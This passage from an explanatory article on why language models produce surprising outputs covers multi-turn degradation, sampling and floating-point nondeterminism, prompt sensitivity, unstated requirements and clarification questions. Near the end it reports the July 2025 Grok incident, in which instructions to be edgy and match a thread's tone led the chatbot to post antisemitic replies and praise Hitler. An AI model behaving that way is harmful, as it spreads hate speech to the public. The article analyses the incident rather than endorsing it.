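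### The mediator and its results

To test the account, Liu and colleagues used the Lost in Conversation benchmark, which compares a complete request with the same request spread over several turns. Their new results show that models keep about 60% of their score and lose about 40% when the request is spread out. The paper also gives two figures that don't match this loss. It reports a "relative performance degradation" of "approximately 60%" for models of every size, which literally means a 60% loss, and its introduction puts the drop at about 30%. The scores below are averages over four kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, calling functions and solving maths problems.

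| Model | Complete request | Spread over turns | Share kept | Spread over turns, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 62% | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 53% | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 64% | 81.9 |

For GPT-5.2, the paper prints 92.7 as the average for complete requests, but its four task scores average 91.1.

The mediator in the last column is a language model that sits between the user and the assistant. It rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request in the user's voice, which the assistant then answers. The mediator follows a short list of rules, and no model is retrained. Another model writes these rules by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests, using five examples for each kind of task. One rule is to assume that a user is not satisfied with the last solution unless they have explicitly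 approved it. Another is to gather every number and detail from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's.

With the mediator, the three models recovered 57% to 62% of what they had lost. The gains were largest for function calls, at 40 to 46 points, and smallest for maths, at 8 to 13. Scores also varied less between repeated runs of the same task. On a consistency scale where 100 means the best and worst of five runs score the same, GPT-4o-mini rose from 54.2 to 68.8, compared with 83.2 for complete requests. Liu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent randomness came from unclear intent.

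Liu and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies on GPT-4o-mini. A summary of the conversation raised the model's average from 53.6 to only 54.7, and a memory system that retrieves facts about the user raised it to 56.5. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. But this also weakens the argument from missing information, because the user has stated every requirement by the last turn. Liu and colleagues say the model usually has the facts but fails to see how to apply them. A better reader could in principle work this out, and the mediator partly does.

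Besides clarifying the request, the mediator keeps the assistant's earlier answers out of the text that the assistant reads. If those answers contained wrong guesses that the model would otherwise have copied, leaving them out should help whether or not anyone had misunderstood the user. The experiment can't separate this from the effect of clarifying the request. It also doesn't show that the mediator learned individual people's habits, because the users were simulated and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, followed fairly uniform logic.

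The equation has the same weakness. It assumes that only the intent matters, which rules out the possibility that an old error could spoil the answer to a clear request. There is some evidence that execution can fail by itself. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) describes two small models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on conversations about financial data. The models became much better at deciding when to ask for clarification, but even when they made the right choice, they still had trouble getting the final answer right. Larger models may do better.

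### What each account predicts

The character and intent accounts can be written in the same mathematical form. Bigelow and colleagues write the probability of an output as a sum over hidden concepts, such as personality traits, and the equation for intents has the same form. We therefore can't tell from a good fit to such an equation whether the hidden variable is a character or a request. Both accounts can also be true of the same answer, as when a helpful but hasty Assistant misreads a vague question. They still lead to different predictions about what goes wrong and what would help. Their defenders state some of the predictions below, and the others follow from the reasoning behind each account.

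| Question | Pattern completion | Character | Incomplete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are surprises random? | Partly: chance decides close calls, but the context sets the odds | Partly: chance picks among the characters that fit the context | Mostly not: runs should agree once the request is clear |
| Does more detail cure them? | Only if it outweighs the examples already in the context | Only if it changes what the context implies about the speaker | Yes, if it supplies the missing requirement |
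| Is the prompt or the training to blame? | Mainly the prompt and the text after it | Both: training sets the usual Assistant and context shifts it | Mainly the prompt, though training supplies the wrong default |
| Does deleting earlier answers help? | Yes, if they contain the unwanted pattern | Yes, if they reveal an unwanted trait | Only if they obscure what the user wants |
| Do opinions shift in substance or only in role? | In neither: the output follows the statements in the context | In role: a different character is speaking | In neither: the model has misjudged what kind of answer the user wants |

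## Whether surprising outputs are random

A user who sees only one odd answer can't tell which of three explanations applies. The simplest is that the answer was an unlucky random sample, in which case running the same context again should usually give a better one. The answer may instead depend on incidental wording, so that a slightly different phrasing of the request would have worked. Or the context may consistently push the model in one direction, in which case nearly every run goes wrong in the same way.

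### How temperature changes the draw

Before a model has probabilities, it has a raw score for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Only the differences between logits matter, and dividing by a small T enlarges them. Suppose two tokens have logits that differ by 1 and no other token has a realistic chance:

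| Temperature | Likelier token | Other token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and picks the token with the largest logit. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

Even a small chance of picking a less likely token adds up over a long answer. If a model had a 99% chance of picking the most likely token at every step, it would do so throughout a 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. Many of the less likely tokens only replace a word with a similar one, but a few, like the year in the question about the British head of state, change everything that follows.

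### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy decoding doesn't sample randomly, so the same context should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. The AI company Thinking Machines explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after each addition. On a computer that keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding a second 4 again leaves 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010, so the total depends on the order. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines, eight numbers that should add up to zero gave 102 different totals when a program added them in random orders.

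Computing each logit involves many sums, and the order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together, as a batch, to use its chips efficiently. In a large batch, there is enough work for each processor core to compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, so two identical requests can get slightly different logits if the server is busier during one than the other.

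The calculations in a language model normally don't depend on which core finishes first, although engineers often explain why outputs vary by saying that the cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics chip gives results that are identical to the last bit. If a server received exactly the same set of requests twice, it would return the same outputs, but no user controls what the others send.

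To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, but from then on the two groups of runs had different contexts.

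The company then rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they add them in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. The change also slowed generation. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one.

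### Rounding errors in long chains of reasoning

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers, in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They ran four small models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

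The worst case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With FP32, a 32-bit format that rounds far less, the standard deviation was zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size that doesn't write out long reasoning, varied by only 1.71 points in BF16. The length of the reasoning model's answers also varied by about 9,000 tokens between set-ups.

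In one of the recorded splits, the most likely next token on one set-up was "know", at 49.75%, with "have" at 43.91%. On another set-up, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a lead of 0.01 percentage points was enough to change the output. Such near-ties were common in the reasoning models. On MATH500, a larger set of problems, more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

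The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME amounts to fewer than three problems, because the set has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point, even though nearly all its answers had diverged. Larger models may have fewer near-ties, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test any with more than 8 billion weights.

Full 32-bit calculation doubles memory use and running time. As a compromise, the researchers store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to 32 bits just before each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than the full 32-bit version and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

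### Small changes of wording

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how accuracy varied when only the formatting of few-shot prompts changed, such as capital letters, spaces and the separators between "Passage" and "Answer". For Meta's open model LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. The typical difference was much smaller, with a median gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten formats across models and tasks. For GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, the median gap was 6.4 points.

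Later studies trace part of this sensitivity to the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring rules reject correct answers in an unexpected form. They gave seven models 12 phrasings of the questions in six benchmarks and had another language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On a science test called ARC-Challenge, this reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across phrasings for Google's Gemma-2 from 28 points under rigid scoring to half a point. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found a similar fault in their own software. When they asked small models to reason before answering the same test, measured accuracy fell from 70–90% to 10–20%. Changing only the scoring program restored most of the lost accuracy.

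Individual answers can change with the phrasing of a question even when the average score is stable. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the 12 phrasings produced either all correct or all wrong answers. For the other 27%, some phrasings produced a correct answer and others a wrong one. These differences roughly cancel out in a benchmark score, but a user who asks a question once may get a wrong answer where another phrasing would have produced a correct one.

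Another part of the sensitivity comes from prompts that hardly state the task. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared minimal prompts with prompts that say what to do and list the permitted answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% across ten minimal prompts and by only 2% to 3% across ten clear ones. The intent account would predict this, since incidental features of a prompt should matter most when the model has little other information about the task. But clear instructions sometimes lowered accuracy when the task was to sort news stories by topic.

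The position of an instruction can matter as much as its content. In a test of five small models, Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction from beside a one-sentence input to before it, but kept the request for an answer after the input. Accuracy fell in all ten comparisons, by 6 to 47 points. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy at sorting news into four categories fell from 75% to 28%, barely better than guessing. The move made little difference on harder reasoning questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest, but did not test, that the models treat a lone sentence separated from its instruction as text to continue. That would fit the pattern-completion account.

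Stronger models answer more consistently when the question is clear. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with three very different prompts: a bare question, a long description of an expert's method, and an order to reply with one letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for wording to matter. Moral judgements have no such ceiling, but *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) still found that five leading models were 90% to 100% consistent when the wording changed.

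Damaged text lowers models' scores more than rephrased text does. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the worst result for each type of change. Rephrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points on average, while typos, stray spaces and similar damage lowered it by 6.5. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to a minimum, lost 5.7 points from rephrasing and 9.3 from damage. The researchers attribute more than a quarter of the variance in the commercial models' results to changes in the prompt, and about half for most of the open models. Because they ran each prompt only once, these shares include any variation between identical runs and are upper limits on the effect of the prompt changes.

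Wording has more influence where there is no single right answer. Companies and researchers often use one language model to grade the output of another, and Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how stable the grades are. One version of their prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and another asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". They measured agreement with kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

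| What changed | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with the temperature near zero | 0.89 |
| The wording, with the temperature near zero | 0.40 |
| Nothing, with the temperature at 0.7 | 0.39 |
| The wording, with human graders | 0.80 |

Rephrasing the question changed the models' grades about as much as ordinary random sampling did, and far more than it changed people's grades. The agreement figure of 0.40 is an average over five models, including GPT-4o, and several kinds of task. Agreement was 0.69 when the models checked an answer against supplied evidence and 0.28 when they rated open-ended responses.

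The effect of wording isn't random. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a test in which models picked 20 genes from the same table of results. Two similar prompts could yield lists with almost no genes in common, even when each prompt gave nearly the same list on every run. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference may have been justified. Still, a user who reran only one of them would have seen a consistent answer and no sign that it depended on the phrasing.

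### When every run makes the same mistake

Some tools for programmers are built on the assumption that if a request has several possible meanings, repeated runs will reveal them. These tools have a model write the same program several times and ask the user a question only if the versions behave differently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested this assumption.

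Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on tasks from three collections of programming problems. The main collection, MBPP, has 378 short Python tasks, each with a description and a set of tests. An earlier team that included Papadakis had rewritten every description in three ways, making it ambiguous, leaving out a requirement or adding a contradiction. Richter and Papadakis had each model write up to 25 programs per task at a temperature of 0.8. They then ran the programs on the same inputs and grouped together those that gave the same outputs. If all of a model's programs for a task fell into one group, the model had interpreted the task in only one way.

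The original MBPP descriptions have gaps too. One asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and strings. Given the list 3, 4.5 and "apple", the function might return 4.5 as the largest number, 3 as the largest whole number, or "apple" as the last item in alphabetical order. Every time, Claude wrote a function that returns the largest number. The benchmark's tests require the largest whole number, which few people would guess from the description. Claude's reading was reasonable but wrong for this user, and repeating the request did not reveal the error.

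As expected, the altered descriptions made the programs less consistent on average. Richter and Papadakis measured inconsistency as the chance that two of a model's programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen test input. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this chance was 2.79 times as high with the altered descriptions as with the originals. But all ten programs still behaved alike on 50.3% to 73.0% of the altered MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration. With 25 programs per task, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%.

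The ten programs often agreed on a wrong interpretation. On 23% to 55% of the altered MBPP tasks, all ten behaved alike and all were wrong, compared with 10% to 16% of the original tasks. Sampling more randomly helped only a little. With the original descriptions, raising GPT-4.1-mini's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced this kind of failure from 15.1% to 10.3% of tasks.

The intent account explains why runs can agree even when the model has misread the request. If the model gives one possible intent a probability of 99%, almost every run will follow it, whether or not it is what the user meant. Agreement therefore shows only that the model strongly favours one interpretation, not that the interpretation is correct, because every run can omit the same requirement.

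A small number of runs can also overstate the agreement. If a model adopts a second interpretation 10% of the time, the chance that ten runs all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. In general, the chance that n runs all miss an interpretation that occurs with probability ε is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Reducing that chance to 5% for an interpretation that occurs 1% of the time takes about 300 runs. Richter and Papadakis estimate that doing this for all 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost more than $391.

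Some shared mistakes don't come from gaps in the request. On LiveCodeBench, a set of difficult competition problems, the models agreed on a wrong solution for 18% to 32% of the original tasks, and altering the descriptions hardly changed that rate. Some problems were probably too hard, and the models failed at them consistently. The alterations were artificial, and real requests may have different gaps.

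### How much chance can explain

The table compares trying again with stating the request properly, by the percentage of tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved.

| Tasks | Altered description, one attempt | Altered description, any of ten attempts | Original description, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 44.0 | 50.7 | 79.7 |
| MBPP, incomplete | 39.1 | 45.9 | 79.7 |
| MBPP, contradictory | 12.9 | 20.1 | 79.7 |
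| HumanEval | 87.9 | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.5 | 35.6 | 30.8 |

On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, nine extra attempts raised the score by 6.7 points, while using the original description raised it by 35.7. Bad luck therefore accounts for only a small part of those failures. In the other two collections, the descriptions include sample inputs and outputs that make up for some of the missing detail, and extra attempts helped at least as much as the original description. Even these gains overstate the case for bad luck, since a user with ten programs still has to work out which one is right.

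Chance affects some features of an answer more than others. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. For the originality of the ideas, the prompt accounted for 36% of the variance and variation between identical runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4% and variation between identical runs for 34%. Some of the ten prompts were near-copies of each other, while others added an example or a creative persona, so the 36% doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

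A mistake that occurs on every run adds nothing to the variance, so shares of variance can't fully settle whether surprising outputs are random. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates the effects of random sampling and wording well. It measures the standard deviation of a model's answers over ten random draws with one wording, and then over 30 wordings at temperature zero. But a model that gave the same wrong answer all 40 times would score zero on both measures. Detecting that kind of error requires an independent statement of what the user wanted, such as the hidden tests in MBPP.

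About 20 runs of each version of the context would be a reasonable start for testing a particular surprising answer. If the answer never recurs in 20 reruns of the unchanged context, its probability is likely below 14%, and chance is a good explanation. If it keeps recurring both in those reruns and under several paraphrases, it comes from something the paraphrases share, such as a missing requirement or the model's earlier answers. Adding the requirement and deleting the earlier answers in separate tests would show which is responsible.

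## Whether more detailed instructions cure the problem

Stating a requirement usually helps. On ambiguous programming tasks, restoring the missing details helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 about five times as much as giving it nine extra attempts. But models follow each instruction less reliably as the list grows, and people often don't know what they have left out.

### What a broad instruction leaves open

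Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as omitting essential requirements from a prompt, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Their example is a developer's prompt for a trip adviser. It asks for personalised recommendations in a friendly, casual tone, rules out bookings, and tells the model to clarify ambiguous preferences, but it doesn't mention weather warnings or visas. Yang and colleagues also list follow-up questions as unspecified, although the prompt partly covers them by telling the model to ask about interests and diet.

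Suppose a user asks this adviser for a seven-day trip to China in July. An itinerary running from Beijing through Xi'an to Shanghai satisfies every stated instruction, whether or not it warns about summer storms or tells the user to check the visa rules. When the prompt doesn't specify whether to include such advice, the model's training determines whether it appears. Post-training favours answers that suit most people, so the default is often sensible, and a developer who reads a few good answers may never notice that the prompt leaves these details open.

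Yang and colleagues estimate how hard such gaps are to find. Suppose a requirement matters for 20% of requests, the model violates it in half of those, and the developer always spots a violation. Each example then has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, so the developer has to read 29 examples for a 95% chance of finding it. The developer has to repeat this check whenever the prompt or the model changes.

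### Sixty requirements, stated and unstated

To measure how models handle requirements that a prompt leaves out, Yang and colleagues collected 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Some came from developers' published prompts. They used GPT-4o to generate the others, either from hypothetical failures or from the output of smaller models, and human annotators helped select the important ones. Each prompt stated 10 of its task's 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half of that task's prompts.

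Each requirement had its own validator, either a short program or a language model with a checking plan, which judged whether an output met it. A person who reviewed 1,095 of the language models' judgements agreed with 95.6% of them.

Omitting a requirement from the prompt lowered compliance with it by 22.6% on average, across GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model o3-mini. Yet in 41.1% of cases the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about weather that could disrupt an activity. Format conventions are much the same everywhere, so post-training can build them in, whereas conditional requirements concern special cases. Developers don't seem to know which requirements they need to state. The models met this standard for 65.2%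 of the requirements taken from published prompts, so much of that text specified what the models would have done anyway.

The guesses were also unstable. Compliance with an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9% across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated ones. Whether the trip adviser gave safety advice for solo travellers, for example, depended heavily on which other requirements the prompt included. After a model update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48% less likely to write product descriptions that were easy to skim. A developer who relied on that default would have lost it even with the same prompt.

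These results mostly favour the intent account. The model supplies what a typical user would want, does worst where that is the poorest guide to the actual requirement, and improves when the developer states the requirement.

### The cost of stating everything

The same study shows that listing every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many. The models met a single requirement 98.7% of the time, but when a prompt stated 19, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B.

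In 11.4% of pairs of requirements, stating one lowered compliance with the other by more than 5%. For instance, a request to make a code explanation accessible to beginners conflicted with a request to describe how the code handles errors. Compliance also fell sharply in cases with no obvious conflict. Llama's compliance with an instruction to mention the availability of transport fell by 63.9% as the list of requirements grew.

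Important requirements are still worth stating. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson planning, models met unstated requirements 59.5% of the time. With 19 requirements stated together, they met the stated ones 78.5% of the time. A developer who cares about visas should still mention them. But every added line can weaken the others, so lines that only repeat the model's defaults are worth removing.

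Yang and colleagues automated this selection in two ways and tested both on Llama prompts with 19 requirements. One program searches for the combination of requirements that gives the best average compliance with all 20, including those left out of the prompt. The other rewrites the whole prompt, using the validators' scores as feedback, and tends to merge related requirements and order them more logically. Average compliance rose by 3.8 points with the first and 5.8 with the second, or 4.8 overall. The first also cut the trip-adviser prompt from about 299 tokens to 170.

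However, the gains were uneven. Product descriptions improved from 83.5% to over 91% with either method, but the trip adviser only improved from 80.3% to about 81%. Both methods also need a list of requirements and a validator for each, so neither would help with a requirement nobody had thought of, such as a visa reminder.

### How many instructions current models can follow

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked newer models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules appeared every time, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The table gives the percentage of essays that broke none of them.

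| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |

This decline is partly due to a longer list giving a model more chances to fail. But if Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably in a list of 80 as in a list of 10, and the failures were independent, about 60% of its essays would have been perfect. None of the 160 essays were, so its reliability on individual rules must have fallen too, perhaps partly because dozens of required words had to fit into a short essay.

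The number of instructions a model can handle is not fixed, and it can be much lower when the rules are harder. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 rules at a time, such as writing exactly three paragraphs while avoiding a certain letter. GPT-5.5's chance of meeting every rule dropped below 50% at seven rules and Claude Opus 4.7's at six. Twelve of the 15 models dropped below 50% at three rules or fewer. Each added rule reduced compliance with rules about structure, which a model has to keep track of throughout the answer, about twice as much as compliance with rules about words.

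Vasileva also found that failures on different rules were nearly independent, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.07. If failures are independent, a model that follows each of seven rules 90% of the time will follow all seven only 48% of the time. Asking the models to plan first did not change the threshold, and letting them correct their work or taking the best of five attempts moved it by only one or two rules.

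None of the three accounts explains these results well. In their version of the intent account, Liu and colleagues assume that execution stays roughly constant once the request is clear, but the models broke these rules even though they were explicit enough for a program to check. A model playing a careless character should break several rules together, but the failures were nearly independent. Copying is also a poor explanation, because the prompts contained no examples of broken rules. A limit on how many demands a model can satisfy at once explains the results better.

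### Negative and conflicting instructions

What an instruction asks for matters, as well as how many instructions there are. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines requests such as naming the capital of France without using the word "Paris", where the instruction has to suppress a word that the question makes extremely likely. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the instruction lowered the word's probability when the model obeyed, but much less, or not at all, when it failed. Mentioning the banned word can also make it more likely, but usually doesn't. The pattern-completion account explains these failures well, since the banned word is the continuation that training has made most probable. Results from one small model don't show how common the problem is in current assistants.

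Training has a similar pull on how models follow programming rules. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models complied more than 99% of the time with rules that matched their usual way of writing code, but compliance was 9.3 points lower for rules that went against it. Positive rules ("use X") also appeared easier to follow than negative ones ("do not use Y"). Anthropic similarly advised telling its Claude 4 models what to do instead of what not to do. The trip adviser's developer might write "offer an indoor alternative for each outdoor activity" instead of "don't leave people stranded in the rain".

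When two instructions conflict and neither has priority, the prompt needs a rule for choosing between them. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) told five small and mid-sized models to adopt two opposed personas at once, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse, and then gave them ordinary tasks, including advising on betting a day's income at the horse races. The models pointed out the conflict in 96% of responses when asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, but half of their responses to the tasks never mentioned it.

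The models followed one persona and dropped the other in 45% of responses. They blended the two in 30%, but 35% of those blends favored one persona. In some pairs, the models consistently preferred the same persona. When told to be both a buyer and a seller, for example, they sided with the buyer far more often. As with the missing visa reminder, the models fell back on a default, and the user had no way of knowing. Telling a model to report any conflict it finds would be a sensible precaution, though Lee and colleagues didn't test it.

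### Whether models ask for clarification

A model could avoid many of these guesses by asking for clarification, but older models almost never did. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested models up to GPT-4.1 on ambiguous factual questions. Most could identify 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When asked to answer, the Claude models requested clarification most often, but still at most about 5% of the time.

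Newer models ask more clarifying questions, but the rate varies widely between models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave models office tasks with incomplete information and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave the shortened questions to agents that search the web and write reports. With the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of cases and showed no sign of noticing the missing details in 55% to 74%. One question was about using the drug tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers deleted the mention of the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu, a smaller agent, wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.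 Across the experiment, the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as they had with the full questions, so checking the sources would not have revealed the problem.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test. It ran five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 versions, on 48 computer tasks with different kinds of information removed. The last column estimates what the success rate would have been if every agent that asked a question had then performed as well as it did with full instructions.

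| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task (%) | Finished within the rules (%) | Estimate with questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 76.5 | – |
| The goal | 13.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Rules, such as which files are off limits | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

An agent without a goal often stops or asks, but one that doesn't know about a rule finishes the job because nothing appears to be missing. The zero is so severe partly because Huang and colleagues supplied tools that could break the rules and judged agents by restrictions nobody had told them about. Still, it is the same kind of gap as the trip adviser's missing visa reminder, and clarifying questions would hardly have helped. People who delegate work to agents should therefore give limits on access and permission priority over matters of style.

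Asking more questions isn't always better either. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), researchers told an agent to ask ten questions before writing each database query. On average, 4.8 concerned real ambiguities, 2.9 didn't matter and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. Training can help models ask better questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about programming tasks matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. An agent in *CLEAT* (2026) learned to respond to 85.6% of vague instructions with a question. Much of other models' failure to ask therefore comes from how developers train them, as the intent account holds.

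### Whether better models will close the gap

Developers of the newest models recommend saying less. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome instead of the process. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that many instructions are redundant, and suggests that the models' default coding behavior has improved. But an evaluation can't detect the loss of a requirement it doesn't measure. Better defaults also do little for users with unusual preferences, like the one who wanted the guest list sorted by first name. A model that asked users what they wanted could serve them too.

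Repeating the 60-requirement experiment on successive generations of models, with the same validators, would show how much of the gap is closing and why. Some simulated users should have typical preferences and others unusual ones, and all should answer the model's questions. If results improve only for the typical users, the models have become better at guessing, but if they also improve for the unusual users, the models have learned to find out what is missing. The experiment should also keep the prompts with 19 stated requirements, because better guessing or asking won't help a model that still drops several of those.

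## Whether the prompt or the training was to blame in real cases

In the experiments so far, researchers could change one line of a prompt and run the test again. A company explaining a failure in a real product usually has one episode to study, in which several things changed at once. Because every output depends on both the prompt and the weights, it can be true both that a different prompt would have prevented the behaviour in the same model and that a differently trained model would have behaved well with the same prompt.

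### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag it in a post, and it replies publicly in the thread. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", a reference to a video game. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that some of the posts followed a message from a troll account calling children who had died in a Texas flood "future fascists". When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler.

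Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update added a set of outdated instructions to Grok's system. They were live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the chatbot on X. To find the cause, the company ran ablations, tests that remove one part at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three lines:

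- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat information already in the post.

None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and the last two could pass for ordinary advice on writing for social media. But in a hostile thread, a reply that reflects the tone of earlier posts will be hostile too, a refusal is seldom engaging, and someone unafraid to offend has no reason to hold back. xAI gave a similar explanation, saying that Grok set aside its "core values" to engage users, reinforced leanings users had already shown in the thread, including hate speech, and followed earlier posts when it should have refused.

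All three accounts of context fit this description. The thread gave the model a pattern to continue, and the line about offending people described a character who might well post such things. The request for engaging replies left out limits that its writers presumably took for granted. Models often missed similar unstated conditional requirements in the 60-requirement study.

xAI removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

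### Rival explanations for Grok's posts

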